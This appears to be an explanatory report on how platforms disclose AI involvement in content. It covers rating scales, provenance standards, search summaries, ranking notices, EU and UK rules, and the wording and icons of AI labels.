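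The rule also affects what developers do, because once the music has made a game level 4, replacing the human artists with AI that does most of their work doesn't change the game's rating.

Averaging would be worse. The average for this game is about 1.3, which would put it near "Automation" and almost completely hide the generated music. The highest-level rule at least gives low ratings a definite meaning, because a game at level 1 contains no generated art, music or text. A simple improvement would be to print all three results, such as "visuals 0, audio 4, text 0". The creator has already worked them out, and a buyer would learn much more from them than from Steam's current disclosures, which put coding assistance and characters' voices under one heading.

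Level 5 has a different problem because it also covers products in which people talk to an AI. A game made without AI, except for one innkeeper whose replies come from a language model, would be level 5, the same as a game generated entirely from prompts. Buyers have good reasons to want to know about the innkeeper, who may say something false or unsuitable for a child. But the innkeeper affects what happens when they play, whereas the rest of the scale describes how the game was made. The European draft that El Ali and colleagues studied had separate clauses for systems that interact with people and for deepfakes. The REAL Rating could make a similar distinction by adding a mark such as "includes live AI" beside the number.

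### Whether to trust it

JPEG Trust, an international standard from the committee behind the JPEG image format, is about trust but deliberately provides no universal score. The draft of its second edition, from ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, states that no single model of trust can suit everybody. It works in four steps:

1. A file carries a signed record of where it came from and what happened to it, in a form compatible with C2PA's.
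2. Software extracts facts from the record, the file's other metadata and the content itself. The standard calls these trust indicators, and they can include a detector's result.
3. A government, platform or user writes a trust profile, which is a set of tests for those facts. One test might be whether anyone resized the image.
4. Software applies the profile to the facts and produces a trust report that lists the result of each test.

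A newspaper's profile could require a camera original with a date and place, while an art site's could require only a named artist. An AI-generated landscape would then fail the newspaper's tests and pass the art site's, and both reports would be right. But a platform that turned either report into a "trusted" badge would have to publish the profile too, or users couldn't know which tests the picture had passed.

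The word "authentic" also needs care because its definitions conflict. ISO calls an item authentic if people can verify or trust that it is what its maker claims, so an honestly declared AI image qualifies. Young and colleagues define authentic media as capture-device recordings of real-life scenes or things, which excludes the same image. A platform could therefore correctly call a picture authentic under one definition and inauthentic under the other.

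JPEG Trust does include one number that looks like a measure of alteration. A creator can record how far an image differs from an earlier version, for example as the root mean square error:

RMSE = √( (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² )

Here *n* is the number of pixels, and *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the brightness of pixel *i* in the two versions, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Suppose a black-and-white photograph of a contract has a million pixels. Changing one digit alters 400 pixels by 200 each and gives an error of 4. Brightening every pixel by 10 gives an error of 10. The harmless adjustment produces an error two and a half times as large as the fraud does, so the number could mislead anyone who took it for a trust score.

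The JPEG Trust standard is still incomplete. According to JPEG, the first part was published in January 2025. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) reports that the second edition of that part was completed in 2026 and that the remaining parts, including a catalogue of trust profiles, were expected in 2026 or early 2027. Until platforms agree on some profiles, JPEG Trust is mainly a language for writing trust tests rather than a disclosure that users will see.

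The search engine Kagi shows users a score. In November 2025 it introduced SlopStop, which lets users report "AI slop" in search results. Kagi's *Introducing SlopStop* (2025) promised a real-time "AI slop score" within the results and defined slop as deceptive or low-value AI content made to manipulate rankings or attention. By that definition the score is a judgement of quality, but AlternativeTo's *Kagi launches SlopStop to flag & downrank deceptive AI-generated content* (2025) describes it as the likelihood that content is AI-generated.

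According to Kagi's *SlopStop* help page, staff review each report, usually within a week, and first decide whether AI made the reported page. If AI made most of the site, typically more than 80% of its pages, Kagi marks the whole site as slop and lowers it in the results. If the site is mixed, Kagi flags the AI page but doesn't lower it. Kagi lowers AI images and videos by default, whatever their quality.

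"Slop" means worthless content, but Kagi's test for it measures how much of a site AI produced. Kagi could therefore flag a reference site whose AI-written pages are accurate and useful, but not a site full of lies that people wrote. The share of AI pages may still be a fair sign of a content farm, because few people generate thousands of pages for any other reason. Kagi also lets anyone challenge a flag, which triggers a new review. But with a label such as "more than 80% of this site's pages appear to be AI-generated", searchers would know what Kagi found and could decide for themselves whether the site is worthless.

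### Disclosures that software reads

Browsers, search engines and archives can use a disclosure only if it is in a form they recognise. Abaris (2026), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, proposes placing it in the HTTP header, the lines of information that a web server sends ahead of each page or file. The new line, called AI-Disclosure, would give one of four values:

- "none", if AI played no substantive part;
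- "ai-modified", if people created most of the content and AI assisted or changed it;
- "ai-originated", if AI produced the core and people then reviewed, edited or guided it significantly;
- "machine-generated", if AI produced most or all of it with little or no human involvement.

The server can add the name of the model and its provider, the date, and who reviewed the result. These values describe AI's share of the work in broad steps and give more weight to human review than the REAL Rating does. The steps are so broad that "ai-modified" covers both a grammar check and an AI summary of a human-written text, although people may well want to know about the summary but not the grammar check.

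Each value applies to everything the server sends in one response. A forum page with 30 human comments and one from a bot gets a single value, and no available value would describe it well. Nothing proves that the value is true, so a content farm could write "none" on every page. Abaris also warns that anyone who handles the page in transit could alter the header, and that software must not rely on it for security decisions. The header would still be easy to add and useful for honest websites, for example to help an archive sort its collection.

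The proposal is also far from an internet standard. It is an individual's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the web's technical rules. The first version, by Abaris (2025), expired before the January 2026 version replaced it.

Source-type fields are more widely adopted. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a list of codes for how an image or other item was made, such as by a camera or by a trained AI model. Google already shows this information in its "About this image" feature. JPEG Trust uses the same list, and so does schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to search engines. But fewer than 1,000 domains use the schema.org property, *digitalSourceType*, according to Google's July 2026 figures on the property's schema.org page.

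Google added the field to its recommended markup for forums and question-and-answer pages in March 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google adds AI bot labels to forum QA structured data*, Google accepts two values, one for content from a trained model such as a chatbot and one for simpler automation such as an automatic reply. Google doesn't require sites to use either. The field marks individual posts, so it can describe the forum page that Abaris's header can't. But it has no value for a person's comment that AI polished, so sites have to treat such a comment as either AI or human.

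Most sites provide no value, so how software should interpret a missing one matters more. Under Abaris's proposal, a missing header implies nothing about AI. By contrast, Tamara (2026) reports in *Google updates Discussion Forum and QA Page markup documentation* that Google treats forum content without the field as human-made. That default saves human forums from having to mark every post. But because so few sites use the field, Google also records nearly every undeclared AI post as human. A later count of AI posts based on those records would be far too low.

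Publishing tools may spread these fields with little effort from authors. A module for Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, automatically writes out a page's disclosure grade in two forms. Drupal's *What machines see* notes that three of the IPTC's codes have no schema.org equivalent yet, so the module publishes the original codes. Small mismatches like this can cause a search engine to ignore a disclosure that the author made correctly.

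### Marking human-made work instead

A platform could label human-made work instead of AI content. This becomes attractive where most content is AI-generated, because fewer items would need labels and the labels would help people find what many of them are looking for. Kagi already does some of this through its Small Web project, which promotes the sites of human creators it has verified.

Buyers can't confirm the mark by looking, which is its weakness. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces, some with no label and some with a true or false label reading "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". The viewers' brain responses did not clearly differ between real and AI faces, and the researchers conclude that people have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. They recommend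 labelling human-made content too, which makes accurate labels even more important. Their evidence is mixed, though, because wrongly labelled faces produced a stronger response of a kind associated with reconsidering, so some viewers may have noticed the error.

Somebody therefore has to certify the work, and it is much harder to prove that a creator didn't use AI than that they did. Photographers have the best evidence because some cameras digitally sign what they capture, but a camera pointed at an AI-generated picture on a screen will sign that photograph too. Writers and illustrators have no such device, though they can keep drafts or record themselves working. The Oxford China Policy Lab reports that digital artists in China have started livestreaming their drawing after platforms flagged their work as possibly containing AI. A livestream shows that the artist drew the picture, but not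 whether the composition came from a chatbot beforehand.

All this work falls on people who did nothing wrong. An established illustrator may find it worth the trouble, but a teenager posting a first comic probably won't, and viewers used to seeing the mark may assume an unmarked comic is AI-generated. Certifying creators once takes much less work than checking every item. But a certified writer can start using AI the following week, so the certifier would need to check new work occasionally.

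The certifier also has to decide what "human-made" allows. If it means level 0 on the REAL scale, novelists who use a spelling checker don't qualify, and neither do photographers whose phones retouch pictures without their knowledge. If it allows level 2, a writer can take a whole plot from a chatbot and still qualify. "No generated text, images or sound" would be a clearer label than "human-made", and easier to check against drafts and project files.

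For news pictures, a mark for verified origin is often more useful than one for human authorship. It would mean that the file's history is recorded and that the record passes its checks. AI-generated work could qualify if its makers disclosed that they used AI, and nobody would have to prove they hadn't.

### What a published score would need

A score should report one quantity and name it beside the number, and a platform that wants to report two quantities should print two numbers. "AI wrote about 10% of the words" and "99% likely that AI was involved" can both describe the bus-fare article without confusing anyone. "Authenticity: 64" can't be right or wrong, because it doesn't name the quantity being measured.

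A probability also has to be calibrated, which means that it matches how often the thing turns out to be true:

P(AI was involved | score = *s*) = *s*

Of 500 posts that get a score of 80%, about 400 should involve AI. If only 250 do, users should read that 80% as 50%. A platform can check this only with posts whose history it knows, and it has to check each kind of content separately because the base rate affects the answer. The scores must also be clearly higher for AI posts than for others. If AI made 20% of all posts, a platform could give every post a score of 20% and be perfectly calibrated, but users would learn nothing about any particular post.

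Levels and trust scores need different tests. Two people who apply the REAL Rating to the same game should choose the same level, and that level should match the studio's records of how the game was made. Goumiri and colleagues provided imaginary research projects to help creators rate consistently, but did not test whether their ratings agree. The makers of a trust score could check whether high-scoring articles later needed fewer corrections than low-scoring ones.

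Users should be able to see how uncertain a score is. Suppose a reviewer samples 20 pages of a large website and finds that AI wrote 17 of them, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval for the whole site runs from about 64% to 95%, so the reviewer can't tell whether the site is over a limit of 80%. Even 170 out of 200 pages gives a range of about 79% to 89%, which still includes 80%. A range, or a plain "most pages", would be less misleading than "85%".

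Platforms should also show the source of the evidence behind a score. The label "The uploader says this is AI-generated" gives people more information than China's "might be" label, and they can judge how far to believe the uploader. Naming the evidence is safer than publishing exact detector scores, which can help people evade detection. A platform could show users the type of evidence and a broad tier, and share the exact figure only with independent auditors.

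Finally, people will try to improve their scores without changing what they do. A content farm with 400 AI-written pages could add 100 human ones and bring its AI share down to exactly 80%, which may be why Kagi says "typically" and leaves itself some discretion. Someone seeking a human-made mark for AI text can rewrite it and try again. If a detector misses 20% of AI texts and attempts are independent, the chance of getting through at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Limits on resubmission, random checks after certification and penalties for false statements would make cheating harder. China's rules already prohibit maliciously fabricating labels. A score that moves a site up or down in search results needs these protections more than one that only informs users, because people gain more by cheating on it.

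## Disclosing AI summaries and AI ranking in search and feeds

A label on a web page or post doesn't cover the AI summary shown above it or the ranking that put it there. A notice that only discloses AI involvement in the summary or ranking leaves out most of what a user could act on.

### How a search engine writes a summary

AI summaries in search generally rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from pages that a search system has just found. For a question about jellyfish stings, the process has four steps:

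1. *Retrieve.* The system searches its index for pages that might answer the question.
2. *Select.* It ranks those pages and passes extracts from the best few to the language model.
3. *Write.* The model combines the extracts into an answer, and may add things it learned in training.
4. *Cite.* The system attaches links to the answer or to individual sentences.

A notice that AI wrote the answer covers only the third step. Before the first step, the company also decides whether to offer a summary at all. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries in late 2024. Google produced summaries for 51% of health queries but only 1% of queries that mentioned Covid or coronavirus. Summaries have since spread to more than 60% of US searches, according to *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface.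 But a searcher who doesn't get one still can't tell whether the system found too little information or the company avoids the subject.

### Sources that never reach the reader

The links in a summary show which pages the system used, but not which ones it rejected. Potthast (2025), in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, argues that this can narrow people's view of their choices, for example when they search for a product. The same could happen with medical advice. If two health sites recommend hot water for a sting and a third recommends vinegar, a summary that uses only the first two will look like settled advice, and both linked pages will support it.

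Potthast, a computer scientist at the University of Kassel, also reports that language models prefer AI-generated text to human-written text during retrieval. A summary could therefore cite a chatbot's rewrite of a doctor's article instead of the original. If it cites two such rewrites of the same article, the reader sees two sources that provide only one piece of evidence. The reader can't tell this from the summary's label, which describes only the summary and not the pages it cites.

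The clearest figures on how much AI tools rely on particular outlets come from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. In October and November 2025, it put 100 news questions to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. On average, 34% of a tool's citations of journalism went to a single news brand, according to Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026). IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) uses the same data but gives the share of answers that used the brand as a source.

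| Tool | Most-cited news brand | Share of the tool's news citations | Share of its answers using the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Google Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 53% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 58% |

ChatGPT has the lowest figure on one measure and the highest on the other. An answer can cite several outlets, so a brand can appear in most answers but get fewer than half of the links.

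The figures are also rough. Google wrote an overview for only 61 of the 100 questions, and the BBC appeared in 32 of those, so the 95% confidence interval for its share is about 40% to 64%. Repeating the test on another day might produce different results. Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, put the same 48 queries to three AI systems every day for a week in June 2023, and most of the answers changed from day to day.

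Disputes and deals between publishers and AI companies may explain some of the pattern. The BBC blocks several AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and it did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. Perplexity still cited it. Perplexity says it respects such blocks but also works with outside companies that crawl the web. The Guardian's licensing deal with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may have helped the newspaper in ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't explain why Google's Gemini also cited the Guardian most.

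Many people would rather have a summary that leans on the BBC than one that gives equal weight to a site they have never heard of, so heavy use of one outlet is not necessarily a fault. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* makes a stronger complaint, that AI companies are making "invisible editorial choices". Someone who reads the news through ChatGPT has no way of knowing that the UK's most popular news outlet is missing from it.

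### Citations that do not support the answer

A visible source may still not support the sentence beside it. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) describes an early test in which people checked four AI search engines' answers to 1,450 queries. The researchers used two measures:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

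Recall averaged about 50% and precision about 75%. The engines tested are long out of date, so these figures don't describe current ones. A label would still need both measures, because an answer with ten statements and one correct link has perfect precision but only 10% recall. In the test, the statements that seemed most fluent and useful also tended to be the least well supported, so readers can't judge support by how good an answer sounds.

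In January 2024, Li and Aral collected nine of Google's early AI summaries and found that two were wrong. A summary about policies to fight inflation included ways to fight deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. A summary about vaccines recommended a tetanus booster for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. Both links led to real pages on related subjects. A more recent BBC study, cited by Interface, found that AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time.

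### Nutrition labels for answers

IPPR proposes standardised "nutrition labels" for AI news, so that people can see where answers come from and how AI companies shape them. According to Tobitt, the labels would show how the tool selects sources, and users would get more choice over their answers. Interface proposes similar labels showing what kinds of sources an AI answer draws on. As answers become more personal, users could choose which kinds of sources they want.

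For the jellyfish summary, such a label might show searchers three useful facts: the answer draws on two health services and a newspaper, one of its six claims has no supporting source, and the newspaper has a licensing deal with the search engine. The company can easily supply the first and third. The second requires checking each claim against the cited page, and if another AI model does the checking, the label should include that model's error rate.

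However, a label on a single answer can't show the concentration that IPPR found, because one link to the Guardian looks unremarkable and the pattern appears only over many questions. To show it, companies would also have to publish regular figures for the whole tool, all using the same questions and counting method. Food labels are comparable because every manufacturer measures calories per 100 grams, but nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for news sources.

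The BBC study that Interface cites shows that a summary can misreport a trustworthy broadcaster. Including and labelling public service media therefore does not guarantee trustworthy results, although Interface suggests it does.

### Matching text to earlier copies

*Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes letting readers highlight a passage on any web page and click "learn more about this text". One part of the panel would show any watermark or other origin record, and the other would list web pages that contain exactly the same words. For a claim that ginger is 10,000 times more effective than chemotherapy, the matches might be fact-checking sites and unreliable social media posts, which would give the reader a reason to doubt the claim.

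The memo also suggests that AI companies could let search engines index the outputs of their free chatbots. Searching for a passage from ChatGPT could then return a match marked "ChatGPT Record" at the top of the results. The closest existing equivalent is Google's set of tools for checking an image's origin, which also requires the user to start the check.

The match has to be exact, and "fuzzy" refers to how uncertain the evidence is. Changing a few words would remove the match, so the method suits copied posts better than AI summaries, which are usually new text. A match can also mislead readers. If a chatbot quotes a doctor's article, its record will contain the doctor's words, and a reader who sees "ChatGPT Record" first may conclude that AI wrote the article. Showing which copy appeared first would help.

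Privacy is a bigger obstacle. The memo proposes publishing only the chatbot's side of each conversation, with personal details removed, but says somebody might still be able to identify the user. It also says that asking users to opt in could make the matches much less reliable.

### What links, warnings and numbers do to trust

These proposals would put more information beside an answer. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults to test the effects of several kinds of added information. Participants read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and climate change. All the answers came from Google's AI summaries and were worded the same for everyone.

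One group saw the plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw it laid out like an ordinary Google result and was falsely told that AI had not written it. Four other groups were told that the text came from AI and saw something extra. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

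| Version, compared with the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Shown as an ordinary search result | +0.043 (no clear effect) | +0.141 |
| With reference links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| With coloured highlighting | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| With a percentage of users who found it helpful | +0.018 (no clear effect) | +0.022 (no clear effect) |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 (no clear effect) | +0.011 (no clear effect) |

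The paper's headline result is that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. The difference is less than 1% of the scale's six-point range, and it may be due to chance. It is statistically significant in the standard analysis, but each person gave nine ratings, which are weaker evidence than single ratings from nine people. Li and Aral therefore also shuffled the group assignments at random 500 times, and about 27% of the shuffles produced a difference in trust at least as large as the real one. Willingness to share also fell, and that drop passed the same test, so the AI notice probably did make people a little more reluctant to share the answer.

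Reference links raised trust slightly, even when one of them was invalid. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in those answers was 0.021 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. Because only one link was bad, this doesn't show that people would accept an answer in which every link was false. But the links also significantly raised trust in the mistaken answer about inflation, where the article about deflation was one of Google's own citations.

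The researchers added the highlighting colours by hand, although the paper describes them as showing the model's confidence. Green meant that Google Search had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The paper concludes that the colours reduced trust whether confidence was high or low. But participants saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange. The experiment can't show that signs of high confidence reduce trust, because nobody saw green alone.

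Orange-only answers scored 0.338 points lower on trust than answers with both colours, and 0.490 lower on sharing. If participants saw the two versions equally often, these figures imply that the orange-only version scored about 0.33 points below the plain AI answer on trust and the two-colour version scored roughly the same as the plain answer, although Li and Aral describe both as reducing trust. Most of the loss of trust seems to come from the warnings, and a good warning should cause some loss.

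The most important result for scores involves the percentage of users who found an answer helpful. The researchers drew these percentages at random, between 65% and 95% for positive feedback and between 5% and 35% for negative. Answers with low percentages scored 0.213 points lower on trust than answers with high ones. The average effect across both was close to zero, so the table shows no clear effect. A meaningless number therefore changed trust about five times as much as the statement that AI wrote the text. This suggests that people may not ignore an unreliable score that a company shows beside its answers.

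A useful score widens the gap between people's trust in correct answers and their trust in wrong ones, so a rise or fall in trust alone doesn't show whether a score works. Suppose that without a score, people rate their trust in correct answers at 4.4 and in wrong ones at 4.3. If a score lowers these ratings to 4.1 and 4.0, it has made people more suspicious but no better at telling the answers apart. If the ratings change to 4.5 and 3.5, the score has helped a great deal. Anyone testing a score should measure this gap, which Li and Aral did not set out to do.

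The effects may also be different today. In an online survey, participants judged Google's early summaries on serious public questions. Those who often used AI already trusted the answers more than others did. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree, so a company that shows unchecked citations may mislead them most.

### Why "ranked by AI" is not enough

A search engine or feed has far more items than it can show, so it first narrows them to a manageable number of candidates. Machine-learning models, trained on people's past behaviour or on ratings by human reviewers, then predict how relevant each candidate is or how the user will react to it. The system combines these predictions into a score, sorts the candidates by score, and then applies rules that remove spam or duplicates and make room for advertisements.

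A simple feed might use this formula:

score = *a* × P(click) + *b* × P(comment)

P stands for the predicted probability, and the company chooses the weights *a* and *b*. Imagine two posts about a beach. The model predicts a 10% chance that a user will click on a lifeguard's warning and a 1% chance that the user will comment on it. For an angry post about parking, it predicts 6% and 4%. If both weights are 1, the warning ranks first, with a score of 0.11 to the parking post's 0.10. If the company raises the weight on comments to 5, the parking post ranks first, with 0.26 to 0.15.

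"Ranked by AI" is true of both orders, so it doesn't explain why they differ. They differ because somebody at the company decided comments were worth five times as much as clicks. The label would also appear on every item, because all the large search engines and social feeds use AI to rank. It might surprise people who think their feed is chronological, but only the first time they saw it. The label would be more useful on a whole feed, where it could distinguish a ranked feed from a chronological one.

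### What the law requires companies to reveal about ranking

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems (the systems that suggest or order content) in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria, why some matter more than others, and any options users have to change the parameters. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling (analysing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests).

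Few people will look in the terms and conditions to find out why a video appeared, and those who do will learn only how the system works in general. The second duty gives people something they can use, but those who switch off profiling to avoid AI ranking may still get it, because a machine-learning model can rank posts by how popular they are with everybody.

On 17 June 2026, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed a fair-ranking requirement that applies only to Google. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until 17 December to comply. The requirement, set out in the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, covers only unpaid results, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, and how high Google places unpaid results relative to those features.

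Under this rule, Google may not consider whether a website advertises with it, has other commercial arrangements with it, or has refused to let Google's AI features use its content. Google must judge its own services by the same criteria as equivalent ones from other companies, but is exempt for up to six months while testing new features. It must also publish enough information about how it ranks results. Websites must get 30 business days' notice of changes they can respond to, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that Google can explain.

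Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, Google must disclose the aim of a change to its key ranking criteria, but not the signals it uses to pursue that aim. For example, it could announce that it will favour first-hand product reviews without explaining how its systems identify them. It may also withhold information that would help people manipulate the results. These limits are reasonable because spammers would benefit most from full disclosure.

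The rule is mainly for publishers, which includes anyone who puts content on the web. It allows them to understand ranking decisions and spot discrimination. Searchers benefit indirectly, and the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) describes the expected benefit as confidence that Google puts the most relevant and highest-quality results first. The rule does not entitle searchers to an explanation of a particular result.

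A companion rule, CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), comes closer to a nutrition label. Imposed on 3 June, it requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately in search, and to give users a clear way to reach the original content. Google must also explain how it chooses which content to credit and how it monitors the accuracy of those credits, according to CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026). CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* adds that Google must explain how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI search features. These explanations cover Google's systems as a whole, so a searcher still won't learn how well the sources support a particular answer.

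### A more useful ranking notice

A better notice would explain an individual result to the user who sees it. The polls on AI labels don't cover what people want to know about ranking, so the example below is based on what a searcher could do with the information. In it, the doctor's article on jellyfish stings ranks third.

| Part of the notice | Example | How the search engine would establish it |
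|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | "Covers first aid for stings. Other medical sites link to it." | Remove each factor in turn and see how far the article falls |
| Personalisation | "Third for you. Sixth without your location and search history." | Run the same search without personal data |
| Payment | "Nobody paid for this position." | Check advertising and licensing records |
| What was left out | "We hid 14 near-copies and 2 pages that broke our spam rules. Show them." | Keep a record of what each filter removed |

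A notice explaining an article's search ranking has to give the reasons that affected its position. A search engine could truthfully call the article "relevant and recent", but the next ten results probably are too. If the article would drop from third place to twentieth without its links from medical sites, the notice should mention those links. It should leave out the publication date if ignoring the date wouldn't change the ranking. The search engine should also test related factors together, because factors can overlap, so that removing either of two has little effect while removing both has a large one. General categories such as "links from medical sites" give searchers a reason without giving spammers the exact formula.

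The personalisation line is the easiest to check, because it compares two lists that the company can produce. A switch beside it should show the other list. Running every search twice would be expensive, but the company could run the second search only when somebody opens the notice. In a video feed, the line might read "You see this because you watched three swimming videos this week", with a button to remove those videos from the calculation.

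Payment needs the most prominent notice, especially inside AI summaries. Potthast describes a study in which researchers had AI insert advertisements into its answers. One published example is a recipe that specifies a brand of baking foil. Only about a third of participants explicitly recognised the advertising, and most found nothing wrong with how informative the texts were. A line at the bottom reading "may contain paid content" wouldn't show readers which sentence someone had paid for, so the notice has to be on the sentence itself. Companies should also disclose licensing deals, even if they insist that the deals don't affect their choice of sources, because readers can't otherwise judge that claim.

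The line about omissions can't cover everything, since any page of results leaves out nearly the whole web. It should cover items that would have appeared if a rule had not removed them, with exceptions for illegal material and privacy. In an AI summary, leaving out disagreement matters more. "Two other health sites recommend vinegar instead" would help someone with a jellyfish sting more than a count of the pages the system read.

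A full notice under every result would make the results hard to find, so most of the notice can go behind a small link. Payment and serious disagreement between sources should still be visible immediately, because the people they affect have no reason to click.

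## Wording, icons and detail: making a label understood

A label informs people only if they notice it and draw the right conclusion. A label that people misread can be worse than one they overlook, because it gives them a false belief. Designers can influence whether people notice and understand a label through its wording, symbol, position and amount of detail.

It seems easier for a label to convey that AI was involved than to convey what AI did. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Zhang, Bandara and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people to see social media content with one of ten label designs or with no label. The labels significantly affected people's belief that the content was AI-generated, a deepfake or edited by AI.

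### Words

The most common wording, "AI-generated", leads many readers to overestimate AI's role. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Altay and Gilardi put this label on news headlines. Readers thought less of the labelled headlines, even when they were true or a person had written them. Altay and Gilardi explain this by saying that readers took the label to mean AI had produced the item entirely, without human supervision. That reading is natural because the label mentions no human contributor, but it is wrong for a headline that a journalist chose from five AI suggestions and then rewrote.

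Later work suggests that readers can understand a mix of human and AI work if the notice describes it. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) tested notices that described both the journalist's and the AI's contributions. With every design, readers mostly recognised which articles were largely human and which were largely AI. In March 2026, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc advised the EU that labels should reflect the degree of AI involvement, arguing that a generic "AI-generated" label can mislead people about how content was produced.

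Softer wording may also help. Prajod and colleagues told some readers that an article "was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", and one-line notices like this did not lower trust. They think this is because the wording didn't suggest that human oversight was missing. That is plausible, but none of their readers saw a plain "AI-generated" label, so the study can't show how much the wording mattered.

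Softening the wording can also make a notice meaningless. The same study's one-line notice for lightly edited articles said that AI had been used to "add an extra layer to the editing process". One participant doubted that their mother would understand this. The doubt seems reasonable, because an extra layer might be a spelling check or a complete rewrite. A notice that names the task, such as "AI translated this article" or "AI wrote the summary", is just as short and much harder to misread.

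### Symbols

Many apps mark AI with a sparkle, a small cluster of stars. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, considers it too ambiguous for a disclosure because products often use it to advertise AI features. A sparkle on a photograph could mean that AI made the picture or that tapping the icon opens an AI editing tool. Friedman is a designer who sells a course on AI interfaces, so he has a financial interest in the subject, but the ambiguity is easy to see on recent phones.

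The European Commission (2026) published three icons with the final Code of Practice in June. All use the capital letters "AI", and two add a word. Publishers can use the icons for free or design an equivalent. The Commission's web page *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains when each icon applies.

| Icon | When to use it | One of the Commission's examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI was involved, or the publisher adds its own text or a layer of further information | A deepfake video marked "voices generated with", followed by the icon |
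| AI GENERATED | AI made everything, and people contributed only the prompt | An entirely AI-made video of a politician |
| AI MODIFIED | AI changed part of something a person had made | A photograph with a politician's face swapped in |

The definition of "AI GENERATED" matches what Altay and Gilardi's readers assumed the words meant, which is a good reason to reserve the icon for fully automated content. Some content fits neither worded icon. If a volunteer asks a chatbot for an article about a local election and then rewrites half of it, the volunteer has contributed more than a prompt, but AI hasn't modified an existing human text. The plain "AI" icon covers this case, though readers will learn what happened only if the volunteer adds an explanation.

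Publishers may also have a legal reason to prefer "modified" in doubtful cases. According to an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, cited by the marketing news site PPC Land, "generated" can imply that a work has no human author. Copyright law doesn't protect such works, so using the word could weaken a publisher's claim.

The Commission tested icon designs on users in several EU countries. The tests measured trust, perceived authenticity of the content, and whether people noticed, recognised and understood the icon. According to the Code, all the designs were easy to notice, but those with a text label did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Respondents said explicit text made the nature of the content less ambiguous.

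This supports putting a word beside the letters, but the Code gives no sample size or scores, so readers can't tell from it how much the word helped. It says the findings and methodology will be published. The Commission's web page makes a stronger claim than the Code, reporting better performance "across all measures". It isn't clear whether better performance on trust would mean that people trusted the label more or trusted a deepfake less. Both documents give "modified" as their example of the added text, so it is unclear whether "generated" did equally well.

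The EU's organic food logo, a leaf made of stars, has been compulsory since 2010 on packaged products with at least 95% organic ingredients (Hartmann, 2025, *Enhancing Sustainability Label Effectiveness Through Logo Design Modification*). In a study of about 500 people in Germany, reported in Yumda's *EU Organic Label*, fewer than 70% clearly identified the logo as an organic mark, but almost 90% did when "BIO" or "ECO" was added. Adding "EU-certified" made no further difference, so the benefit came from saying what the symbol meant. An AI icon may need explanatory wording even more, because "AI" could refer to anything from a translation to a faked scene of an arrest, whereas "organic" is a single claim.

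### On the content or behind a tap

A platform can print a label on the picture, show it beside the post, or put it in a menu or description that people have to open. The last option keeps the screen tidy, suits people who don't care how a post was made, and leaves room for a proper explanation.

The drawback is that some people don't open it. One design that Kusters and colleagues tested showed extra information when readers moved the mouse over an icon. Nine of the 32 participants overlooked this, although they had come to a laboratory specifically to evaluate such notices. People scrolling through a feed would probably overlook it more often.

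Readers miss visible notices too. Prajod and colleagues put a notice at the top of each article and told their 40 participants to read it first, but six later said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six, so the results describe only people who had read the notices.

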